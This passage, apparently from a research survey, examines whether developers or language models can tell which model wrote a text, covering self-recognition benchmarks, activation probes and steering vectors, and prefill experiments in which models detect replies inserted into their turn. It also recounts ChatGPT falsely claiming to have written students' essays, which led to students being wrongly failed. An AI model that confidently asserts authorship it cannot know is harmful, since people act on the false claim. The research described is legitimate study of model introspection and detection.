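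Early access gives the developer a bigger advantage. Before release, only the developer and its chosen testers can sample a model, and a detector trained on the model's predecessors may miss nearly everything the new model writes. The lead may not last long, since Nakajima and Mizuno needed only 3,164 rewrites to train each dedicated detector. Commercial detectors can take longer to catch up. In September 2026, Pangram was still missing 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The model's newness may not fully explain this, because Pangram did well on some other recent models and badly on some older ones.

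The developer also knows which variants exist. It can sample internal models, retired versions and copies it has fine-tuned for particular customers, and it can train its classifier on the standing instructions that businesses give the model. An outsider may not know that a variant exists, and may lose access to a version when the developer retires it. Terms of use can also restrict outsiders. Nakajima and Mizuno, for example, left Claude out of their study because of Anthropic's requirements.

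A developer's advantage in attribution is limited because, with rivals' models, it is in the same position as everyone else. It has to buy samples under the rival's terms, and it can't sample a model the rival hasn't released.

No published study seems to have had a developer with full access and a well-equipped outsider attribute the same texts. The closest comparisons test only part of the question. Nakajima and Mizuno imitated the developer's early access, but both sides used the same kind of classifier and neither used the source model's probabilities. Other tests compare scoring by the source model with scoring by a surrogate. These do use the source model's probabilities, but they mostly measure detection, and the outsider doesn't train a classifier on samples. It is therefore unknown whether a developer could tell Claude from Kimi K3, for example, or one version from the next, by adding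 its model's probabilities and activations to a classifier that anyone could train.

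## Can a language model recognise its own writing when asked?

The simplest way to check whether a chatbot wrote a text is to paste it in and ask. In 2023 the answers were nearly useless. By late 2026 the best models could usually tell which leading company's model had written an unedited text, but they recognised their own writing and their rivals' equally well. They seem to recognise these styles much as an experienced reader would, so a developer gains little by asking its own model instead of another company's.

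### "Did you write this?"

In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce told final-year students that ChatGPT had replied that it wrote their essays. The instructor had run each student's last three assignments through ChatGPT twice, and gave a zero to any assignment for which it replied both times that it was the author. The Washington Post reported that the university later cleared several students, while one admitted to having used ChatGPT in the course. Rolling Stone reported that when a Reddit user asked ChatGPT the same question about a passage from the instructor's doctoral dissertation, it replied that it could have written the passage.

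ChatGPT had no way of knowing. A language model's weights don't change while it writes, so the model retains nothing of a text after the conversation ends. When somebody pastes an essay into a new conversation and asks whether the model wrote it, the model has no record of what it wrote for other people. Some chatbots can now search records of earlier conversations, but only the same user's. Otherwise the model has to judge by the text alone. Researchers use the term "self-recognition" for a model's ability to identify its own writing.

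OpenAI's 2023 advice to teachers warned that when ChatGPT is asked whether it wrote an essay, its answers are "random and have no basis in fact". If they had been as random as coin flips, asking twice would have produced two false yes answers for a quarter of the essays that students had written themselves. The real answers may have been worse than random. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, tended to claim a text as its own regardless of who wrote it. A model that answers yes for 90% of texts would answer yes twice for at least 81% of them.

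### The experiments of 2024

Panickssery and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model. Each model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which also contained summaries by people. A model then saw its own summary next to one by a person or another model and had to pick its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from human ones, and GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its own from GPT-4's. All three did worse when shown one summary at a time, and only GPT-4 could still distinguish authors with any accuracy.

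Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%, averaged over questions about authorship and quality. The researchers therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

After fine-tuning on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both recognised their own summaries with over 90% accuracy. Fine-tuning also made them favour their own summaries more as judges, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more often it rated them above the alternatives. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes this preference, so they labelled the summaries with their authors and then swapped the labels. On one collection of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary had their own name on it. On the other, the labels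 made no clear difference, and the researchers did not consider the causal link proved.

Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Me, Myself, and AI*, built a large set of questions about what a model knows of its own situation, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* lists self-recognition as one of its seven categories. In the self-recognition test, a model continues the opening of a human text and later has to tell its continuation from the person's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. But none of the texts came from a different model, so a model could pass by detecting which continuation a machine wrote and assuming that it was the machine, without being able to attribute the text to itself rather than to another model.

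Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found no consistent self-recognition in ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They adapted the idea of bank security questions by having each model write questions whose answers should help it identify itself, such as a request to choose any entity and describe three of its unique powers. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose. Each model then saw a question with two, three or five of the answers and had to pick its own.

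When choosing between two answers, some models picked their own more than half the time, and others much less often. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only 30% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, so GPT-3.5 systematically mistook Claude's answers for its own. The models largely agreed on whose answers to choose, and except for GPT-4, the order in which they ranked each other resembled public rankings of ability. The pattern was the same when the researchers instead asked which answer the models preferred, so the models were apparently picking the best answer.

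Some models recognised their own answers to a few questions over 90% of the time, usually because they had refused to answer, begun with a stock phrase or used unusual formatting. No more than five of the ten models scored above 70% on any one question. Models did no better on questions they had written themselves, so they don't seem able to predict what would make their answers recognisable.

### Newer models, one text at a time

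Someone checking a suspect text usually has only that text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models under this condition, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, such as stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length and answered yes or no when asked whether it had written each one.

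Only a tenth of the texts were a model's own, so a model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time, and no model did better. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, although longer texts should contain more evidence. The lowest score on the long texts, 11.4%, was close to the 10% that a model would get by always answering yes.

Falling short of 90% doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its texts. Suppose a model said yes to 80% of its own texts and to 20% of the others. It would clearly be telling them apart, but its accuracy would be only 80%. A better measure here is the F1 score, which combines the share of yes answers that are right ($P$) with the share of its own texts that the model claims ($R$):

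$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

All ten real models had an F1 below 30%, compared with 44% for the hypothetical model and 18% for a model that always answers yes.

Bai and colleagues also gave the models a list of all ten names and asked which had written each text. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author. In their written reasoning, models often associated good writing with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini. When asked who it was, GLM-4.5 answered Claude half the time.

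That near-chance result no longer holds for the best models. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 almost always named the right company for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Bai and colleagues asked for the exact model rather than the company. But seven of the ten models they used were the only one from their company, so recognising the company would have been enough to identify those seven.

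Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version of Laine and colleagues' test on 18 models in *AwarenessBench*. The study appeared in September 2026, but its newest models date from August 2025. Each model continued the first 128 characters of a human text and then saw its continuation next to the person's. In some questions, the model had to say which of the two authors it was. In others, it saw a second pair of texts by the same two authors and had to match each text to its author. A model can do this matching by comparing styles, without knowing that it is one of the authors.

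Guessing would score 50 on this test. On most abilities in the benchmark, the models on average closed 22% to 46% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. If that holds for self-recognition, they averaged between 61 and 73 on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on all 15 abilities. All three people in a pilot study answered every self-recognition question correctly.

### Why the results conflict

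These studies asked different questions about different texts, so their results don't necessarily contradict one another. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) ran the same 21 models from seven companies under several of these conditions. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The texts were summaries, replies in conversations, answers to safety-related questions, and code.

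Much of what looked like recognition was a preference for the better text, as Davidson and colleagues had suspected. When St. Amand and colleagues showed models pairs of texts, the models that more often correctly picked out their own text also more often picked it as the better one. One rate accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the kind of text.

To see what remained apart from quality, they used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted a line to the results:

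$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \times \frac{\text{rating gap}}{100}$$

The rating gap is the model's own rating minus its rival's. For pairs, $b$ was 0.15, so accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points in the gap. By this fit, GPT-4.1 would be right about 67% of the time against GPT-4o mini, which is rated 96 points lower, and 48% against Claude Opus 4.1, which is rated 34 points higher. The choice of rivals can therefore make the same model look good or bad at self-recognition.

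The constant $a$ is the accuracy against a rival with an equal rating, where a difference in quality should help little. Guessing would give 50% in both columns of the table.

| Model | Pair of texts | Single text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
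| Average of all tested | 59.9% | 54.0% |

Most models were therefore somewhat better than chance even without a difference in quality, at least as far as the ratings measure it. But the single-text figures are too low for practical use. Suppose Claude Opus 4.1 answers yes for 61.5% of its own texts and 38.5% of others, and that it wrote one in ten of the texts. A yes would then raise the chance that it wrote a text only from 10% to 15%.

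### Pairs and thresholds

Pairs are easier than single texts partly for statistical reasons. Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model in effect gives each text a score for how much it seems like its own. The scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's own texts score higher by $X$ on average. With a pair, the model picks the higher score. With a single text, it needs a threshold for saying yes. If half the single texts are its own, the best possible accuracies are

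$$\text{pair: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad \text{single text: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{X}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below $z$. If $X$ is 1, the model is right 76% of the time with pairs and at most 69% with single texts.

The drop in the table is much larger than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% with pairs, so it could have reached about 68% with single texts, but it reached only 51.4%. A badly placed threshold is a likely explanation, because a model that gives nearly every text the same answer scores about 50%, even if it can tell the two texts in a pair apart. GPT-4.1 did better with single texts than with pairs, perhaps because it was more likely to pick the better text when shown a pair.

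Models differ in whether they tend to answer yes or no. GPT-4 could tell authors apart in the single-summary test, but Panickssery and colleagues report that it was extremely unwilling to claim any summary, including its own. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never answered yes. GPT-5's reasoning for one refusal was that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues suggest that companies may have deliberately trained their models not to recognise themselves, to avoid an appearance of self-consciousness. They have no direct evidence of this, and ordinary training to avoid unsupported claims could have the same effect.

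A developer can partly get round such reluctance by reading the probability that its model gives to "yes" instead of the answer. If the probability is typically 4% for the model's own texts and 1% for others, the model always answers no, but a threshold of 2% would still separate many of them. The developer can find a suitable threshold by testing texts of known origin. This works only if the probabilities differ between the model's own texts and others. An outsider can do the same with any model whose provider reveals the probabilities.

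Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Surgery* that a model can hold more information about authorship than its answers show. They tested three small open models, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Each model saw one text at a time, written by itself, by a person or by another model, and was asked whether the text was its own. Average accuracy was between 39% and 49%. They then used labelled examples to find which patterns of activations in each model's last layer were typical of its own texts and which were typical of the others. For each new text, they calculated which set of patterns it fitted better and altered the activations so that the model gave the corresponding answer. Accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek.

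This does not show that the models had learned to recognise their own writing, because a separate classifier made the decision and the altered activations made the model repeat it. The classifier learned from labelled examples, much as those trained by outsiders do. Its accuracy also depended on who wrote the alternative text. Qwen's version was right 99.5% of the time when the alternative was human text, but 73.5% with DeepSeek's text and 66% with Llama's.

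### Length and the kind of text

A model that usually writes longer answers than its rivals could pick out its own by length alone. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct, when shown pairs of texts, could tell its own from those of comparable models, but it did worse after the researchers evened out the lengths. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length, so it may account for part of the accuracy that remains when ratings are equal. Length can also affect the results when both answers are equally long. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, longer pairs of answers strengthened the models' tendency to choose a particular position, such as the last.

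How well a model recognises its own writing also depends on the kind of text. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising its own news summaries, but in an earlier experiment with ten-sentence fables, which Panickssery and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 did better and GPT-4 was right less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse on code when it reasoned before answering than when it answered at once. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused most of the safety-related requests, so recognising its own answers to them could mean little more than noticing a refusal.

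### Special access or a familiar style?

When a model processes a text, it computes the token probabilities that detectors such as DetectGPT use, and no rival model has them. If the model could use these probabilities when answering, it should recognise its own writing better than an equally capable rival could, even one given many examples of the model's style.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*. They had 15 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, write 1,000 texts each. Each model then labelled all of these texts, plus 1,000 human ones, as human or machine. This is a detection task, but any special access a model has to its own writing should help, because a model that recognises a text as its own can label it as machine-written.

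No model was most accurate on its own texts. Yuan and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy on its own texts with its accuracy on those of other models from the same period. Of the 15 models, four did better on their own texts and three did worse, by statistically significant margins. An earlier study by Ji and colleagues had found that six models did better on their own texts, a result Yuan and colleagues attributed to chance or error.

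Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best detector overall, but it was worse at detecting its own writing than that of the other 2026 models. Its accuracy was 94.2% on its own texts and about 99.2% on theirs. The human texts were the same in both cases, so it missed roughly 11% of its own texts and 1% of the others. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were all better at spotting Gemini's texts than Gemini was. One possible reason is that a model's own phrasing doesn't stand out to it, though the experiment can't show that.

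The results by Desai and colleagues suggest that attribution also relies on familiarity. Fable 5.2 recognised texts by GPT and Gemini even though it had no special access to those models' workings, so style is evidently enough for that. Special access should have helped it to tell Claude's texts from Kimi K3's, because the two models' probabilities differ, but it mistook most of Kimi K3's texts for Claude's. It also tended to name an older model from the right company, as one would expect if it had learned these styles from training data, which contain more text from older models.

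Training can teach a model to claim another model's style as its own. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B to claim texts by Qwen 3.0 30B, and it also claimed them in kinds of test it had not been trained on. When it later ranked models' answers by quality, it placed Qwen's an average of 1.14 places higher than before. The reverse experiment, in which Qwen learned to claim texts by GPT-OSS 120B, had a weaker effect in the same direction.

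A model might still have special access in some situations. For example, it might notice within a conversation that somebody else has written part of its reply, a technique called prefill. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports evidence that some models check such text against their earlier internal activity. That activity is gone once somebody pastes the text into a new conversation. St. Amand and colleagues placed texts from elsewhere in the position where a model's own earlier replies normally appear. In this setup, accuracy on single texts against equally rated rivals averaged only 51.6% over 12 models.

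A model that expects a test could also mark its writing so that it can recognise it later. *A mirror test for LLMs* proposes a game in which a model sees the outputs of two unlabelled sources, one of which is the model itself, and has up to 20 turns to work out which one it is. A good strategy is to write something very odd in one turn and look for it in the next. Success would show that the model can plan ahead, but not that it can recognise an ordinary essay it wrote.

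A developer that wants a reliable answer would do better to train a model for the task than to ask its chatbot. Panickssery and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and raised its accuracy above 90%. This amounts to building a classifier, which an outsider can also do with samples of the model's writing. The trained model needn't be the one that wrote the texts. OpenAI found that RoBERTa was better than GPT-2 at detecting GPT-2's output.

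## Do a model's internals show what it produced?

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, might contain evidence of who wrote the text that is missing from the model's probabilities and answers.

Classifiers trained on a model's activations separate machine writing from human writing very well, even when the prompt is missing and simple probability scores fail. But an outsider can train a similar classifier on an open model's activations, and there is little evidence that activations show which model wrote a text. Some models also recognise their own replies within a conversation, but not in a way that helps with text found elsewhere.

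### How to find and test a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3 8B. Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the model's own texts tend to lie in one region and other texts in another, the line from one average to the other gives a direction that separates them:

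$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{own}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{own}} - \bar h_{\text{other}} \rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for text $x$, and the bars mark averages over texts of known origin. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for the model's own texts and (1, 1) for others. The difference is (2, 0), so $v$ is (1, 0). A new text at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, which is closer to the average score of the model's own texts, 3, than to that of other texts, 1.

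A direction found this way may reflect something other than authorship, such as length or a cheerful tone. Researchers therefore check whether it still separates texts on new topics or from new sources. They can also change the activations while the model is running, either by adding a multiple of $v$, which is called steering, or by removing the direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

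In the example, steering with $\alpha = 3$ moves the new text to (5.5, 4), and removal moves it to (0, 4). If steering or removal changes the model's answers about authorship but not its answers to unrelated questions, the authorship answers probably depend on that direction. The direction may still be a poor detector, because those answers may often be wrong.

### The authorship vector in Llama 3

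The best-known example has this weakness. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed Llama 3 8B Instruct one text at a time, along with the source article and writing instructions, and asked whether it had written the text. They counted the model as correct if it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human text written for the same task, so guessing would be right half the time. They also tested the base model on its own texts.

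The last column of the table comes from a related experiment with pairs of texts. It shows how often the chat model's own text had a lower perplexity than the human text, meaning that its tokens were on average more probable under the model.

| Kind of text | Chat model right | Base model right | Own text had lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN articles | 57.2% | 50.0% | 80% |
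| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% | 54% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% | 64% |
| Continuations of human texts | 65.8% | 48.5% | 99% |

The chat model did better than chance on three of the four kinds of text, and the base model on none. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model probably learned what its own writing is like during chat training. But it made little use of its probabilities. On continuations, choosing the text with the lower perplexity would have been right 99% of the time. The model's judgments correlated only weakly with perplexity, at most 0.16.

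To find the direction behind these judgments, the researchers took 290 pairs of texts for which the model had correctly claimed its own text and denied writing the human one. They averaged the difference between the model's activations for the two texts just before it answered, then subtracted the parts associated with saying "A" or "B", "yes" or "no", and "I" or "she". Steering with the resulting vector about halfway through the model's layers made it either claim or deny writing every text in the test. With steering, it also claimed a news report about election lawsuits, replying "I think that I wrote this!" Adding the vector at that layer had no effect on an unrelated task about people's names.

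Removing the vector cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% of texts to under 30%. Adding the vector only to the tokens of the text the model was reading made it more likely to claim that it had written that text. When the model was shown two texts, this could also change which one it chose.

The vector is far better at controlling the model's claims of authorship than at indicating who wrote a text. Removing it reduced those claims whether or not the model was the author. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. It was slightly more active on average for the model's own texts, even in the base model, which couldn't use the difference to answer. But in the chat model, its activity correlated only weakly with the probability of a correct answer (0.11 to 0.14 in absolute value). A developer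 that used this vector as a detector might mostly just identify texts with a chatbot's tone.

### Activations when the prompt is missing

A classifier trained directly on activations doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small chat models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences. Each model then read its own summaries and human-written ones, and a simple linear classifier learned to distinguish the two using the activations at a middle layer, averaged over all tokens.

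They compared this with the model's perplexity, which ranks texts the same way as average log-probability. The table shows the AUROC for each method, with and without the article and instructions.

| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
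| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

When the prompt was available, perplexity distinguished a model's own summaries from human ones nearly as well as the activations did. Without the prompt, perplexity was no better than guessing for the Llama models and worse than guessing for Ministral, because the human summaries usually had lower perplexity than Ministral's own. The activations worked almost as well without the prompt as with it. This is the most promising result in this line of research for a developer that finds a text without its prompt.

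The result doesn't depend much on obvious differences between the summaries. When Ardoin and colleagues removed capitals and punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Classifiers trained on one news topic, such as technology, also worked on others, such as entertainment.

But the comparison favours the activations. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled summaries, while perplexity is a fixed formula and one of the weakest probability scores. A fairer test would include two-model scoring, which also works fairly well without the prompt, and a classifier trained on the words alone. The machine summaries also all followed the same instructions, which asked for a neutral, journalistic tone, so the classifier may have learned to recognise text written to those instructions.

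The study calls this ability self-recognition, but what the classifiers learned was mostly detection. Ardoin and colleagues kept each model's classifier and had the model read summaries by the other models:

| Model that read the texts | Accuracy on its own summaries | Accuracy on other models' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.9% | 77% to 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 94% to 99% |
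| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.0% | 94% to 99% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.7% | 95% to 98% |

A high figure in the last column means the classifier often labelled another model's summaries as the reading model's own. All three Llama classifiers were slightly more accurate on Ministral's summaries than on those they had trained on. Ministral's classifier was more selective, perhaps partly because Ministral's summaries were the longest, averaging 44 tokens, compared with 31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 for people.

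None of these classifiers was trained on a competitor's text labelled "not ours". A developer could add such texts to the training data, but the task would probably still be harder, as it was for the classifier Zhou and colleagues trained on Qwen's activations.

### A model is less uncertain about its own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five open chat models answer the same 20 prompts. They then had each model read all the answers and measured its average entropy, or how uncertain it was about each next token. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference.

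The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token in those with about 70 billion. In OLMo 3 32B, the first stage of chat training produced the effect only for text in the assistant's place in a conversation. The next stage trains the model on preferences between answers, and after it the effect also appeared for text without chat formatting. That is closer to how a developer would examine a text they had found.

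These are averages over many tokens and only 20 prompts, and G. and Lindsey did not measure how often the method would attribute a single text correctly. When Wang, Rushing and colleagues used average entropy to detect OLMo's text, access to the source model didn't improve detection. The difference in entropy also depends on the instructions. Llama's entropy rose when it wrote as one character and read the text as another, so a developer who doesn't know a user asked for a pirate's voice would lose some of the signal.

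The internal evidence may also overlap with the evidence from token probabilities. G. and Lindsey found activations that track how surprising each incoming token is. Steering Llama towards the pattern for surprising tokens made it more uncertain about what came next. A model may therefore be less uncertain about its own text partly because the tokens are less surprising, which likelihood scores already measure.

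### Detectors that use another model's activations

Most detectors based on activations don't need the source model. *RepreGuard* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran pairs of human and machine texts through Llama 3.1 8B, although the machine texts came from ChatGPT, an early Claude model, Google's PaLM and Llama 2 70B. For each layer, it found the direction along which the activation differences within pairs varied most. A new text's score is its average position along these directions, over all tokens and layers.

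RepreGuard's reported AUROC averaged 0.949, compared with 0.890 for Binoculars, one of the best likelihood methods. But these figures can't be ordinary AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. Fast-DetectGPT used the training texts only to set its threshold, yet its figure for ChatGPT's text ranges from 0.746 to 0.950 depending on those texts. The figures behave more like accuracy at a chosen threshold, so part of RepreGuard's lead may come from a threshold that carried over better to new texts.

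RepreGuard did badly in a later comparison by Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, which tested detectors on a different kind of text from the kind they were trained on. It averaged 0.60 over 16 such tests and scored close to chance in about half of them. These scores again look like accuracies at a fixed threshold, so RepreGuard may rank texts better than they suggest.

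Their own method is simpler and worked much better. Llama 3 8B reads the text, and the detector takes the model's activations at the last token, when it has processed the whole text. At each layer, the detector reduces these activations to 100 numbers and applies a linear classifier, known as a probe. It then averages the probes' scores over all layers. *SV-Detect* (2026) similarly scores a text along one direction per layer, but trains a small classifier on those scores.

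The table compares the probe with two likelihood methods and a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Each AUROC is an average over four tests. RoBERTa and the probe were always trained on texts that differed from the test texts in the way given in the first column.

| What differed (test collection) | Average log-probability | Binoculars | RoBERTa | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and type of writing (DetectRL) | 0.745 | 0.929 | 0.853 | 0.974 |
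| Language (MultiSocial) | 0.685 | 0.753 | 0.764 | 0.895 |
| Source model (RAID) | 0.729 | 0.924 | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| Writing task (TSM) | 0.492 | 0.558 | 0.788 | 0.892 |

The probe did best in every row. Its lead over Binoculars was smallest where Binoculars was strong, and largest on TSM, whose tasks include extending a human paragraph and changing a text's style. On TSM, the likelihood methods were barely better than guessing. The probe needed only 10 to 100 training texts to nearly reach its best performance. On human texts that an AI had edited, its score rose with the amount of editing, even though it was trained only on texts labelled human or machine.

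None of this requires a developer's access. A probe trained on the activations of Llama 3 8B, an open model, distinguished GPT-4's text from human writing with an AUROC of 0.981, though it had seen no GPT-4 text in training. The probe works because different models' texts differ from human writing in a similar way, but that similarity doesn't help identify which model wrote a text.

Llama's activations also seem to contain some information about the source model. Quaremba and colleagues observed that texts from different source models formed distinct groups, but they did not use this to build an attribution tool or test whether the source model's own activations would work better than Llama's. No published study seems to have made that comparison with the same texts and training, so we don't know how much of an advantage a developer gets from having exclusive access to its model's activations.

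### Recognition within a conversation

A model that is still in the conversation where it wrote something has more evidence of what it wrote than the text alone. It stores activations for each earlier token and uses them to produce the next one. If somebody has replaced part of its reply, these stored activations may not match the text.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests whether Claude models use such a mismatch. The researchers showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. They then used prefill to force an unrelated answer, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the answer was an accident.

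In other trials, they added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence, before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern for a different word served as a control. Adding the pattern for "bread" after the forced answer did not have the same effect. The model was therefore at least partly checking its reply against its earlier internal state. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and weaker or absent in other Claude models.

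G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to "think of a food" and forced its reply to begin with "Haggis is". The model correctly reported that somebody had started the reply for it. They then replaced its stored activations for the question with those for a request to describe haggis. On five topics where the model had reliably noticed the forced opening, the probability that it reported one had been between 56% and 99%. After the replacement, it fell to under 1% on four topics and 16% on the other. The opposite replacement made the model deny writing replies that it had written.

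The replacement worked even when they made it after the reply, just before the model gave its verdict. When they made only the part of the change that involved the activations that track surprise, the verdict stayed the same, while the rest of the change had the full effect. The verdict on who wrote the reply therefore depends on something other than how surprising the text is to the model, which may help explain why Llama 3 8B made so little use of its own perplexity.

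Models can sometimes detect an inserted reply without using their earlier activations. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some recent models can identify inserted replies, but they rely partly on clues such as leftover formatting.

### Whose turn was it?

A chat model can also use labels to identify where a message came from. Before the model reads a conversation, software adds hidden markers that show whether each message came from the user, the assistant or the system (the operator's instructions). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested how 25 open models use these markers. They presented each of 150 short, neutral descriptions under all three markers, so only the marked source differed. The researchers, not the models, had written the descriptions.

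In 13 of the 25 models, activations distinguished the assistant's message from the same text in the user or system position. Seven of the 13 also recognised the message as their own when asked, which the researchers defined as answering "you" at least 10 percentage points more often than for a user or system message. Qwen3.8 27B, for instance, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for messages in the assistant's position and at most 0.07 for the others. The other six did not recognise the message, and the remaining 12 models showed neither the internal difference nor recognition.

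To test whether the internal difference caused the recognition, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models, one of them both with and without reasoning. They gave the assistant's message the values it would have had as a user's message, but only along the eight directions in each layer where assistant and user messages differed most. Every model then claimed the message as its own at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made every model more likely to claim a user's message, though by widely varying amounts. The models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about a number in the message or an unrelated multiplication.

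The edits also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a number-guessing game, the writer of a message announced that they had chosen the secret number. A model should therefore wait for a guess if it wrote the message, and make a guess if the user wrote it. In models that could play the game reliably, the edits made them more likely to take the role that matched the altered source.

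Recognition can depend on small details of formatting. Qwen's software inserts an empty reasoning section into the assistant's earlier messages. Li and colleagues found that, when Qwen answered without reasoning first, leaving this section out lowered the probability that it claimed its message from 0.79 to 0.10. Five of 17 models recognised their own message when it came after a user's request instead of opening the conversation.

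In these results, the models identified a message's position in the conversation, regardless of who wrote it. A developer who finds a text online needs to know whether the model wrote it. Such a model may identify a human essay as its own if somebody puts the essay in the assistant's position. When the model's own essay is pasted into a user's message, the markers correctly show that the user supplied it, but they do not show who wrote it.

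The stored activations used in the prefill experiments don't solve this problem either, because they belong to one conversation. To recreate them, a developer would need the whole conversation to run through the model again. Recreating them could still help when someone produces a transcript, including the prompt, and claims the model wrote the replies. But the results from Ardoin and colleagues suggest that ordinary probabilities may be nearly as useful as activations in that case, at least for telling the model's replies from human ones.

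### Running an image generator backwards

With images, a developer can use its model in another way, by checking whether the model can reproduce the suspect image. An image generator $G$ turns an input $z$, which starts as random noise in many systems, into an image. The developer searches for the input that brings the output as close as possible to the suspect image $x$ and measures the remaining difference:

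$$\text{error}(x) = \min_z \; d\big(x, G(z)\big)$$

RONAN and LatentTracer test whether a generator made an image by searching for an input that reproduces it. If the generator made the image, an input that reproduces it almost exactly should exist. For a photograph or another generator's image, the best match is usually worse. AEROBLADE avoids the search by using only the part of the generator that compresses and restores images, since images the generator made tend to change less in this process. Any generator can easily reproduce a plain blue sky, so a low error is stronger evidence when the image is detailed. AEROBLADE also can't easily distinguish generators that share the same compression stage.

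This works because a generator can produce only a small fraction of all possible images exactly. But a language model that samples without top-k or top-p limits gives every token some probability at each step, so for any text, some series of random draws would make the model write it word for word. The reconstruction error would be zero for both the model's own essay and one by Virginia Woolf. The two differ only in how likely the necessary draws are. This is the probability of the text, which likelihood scores already measure.

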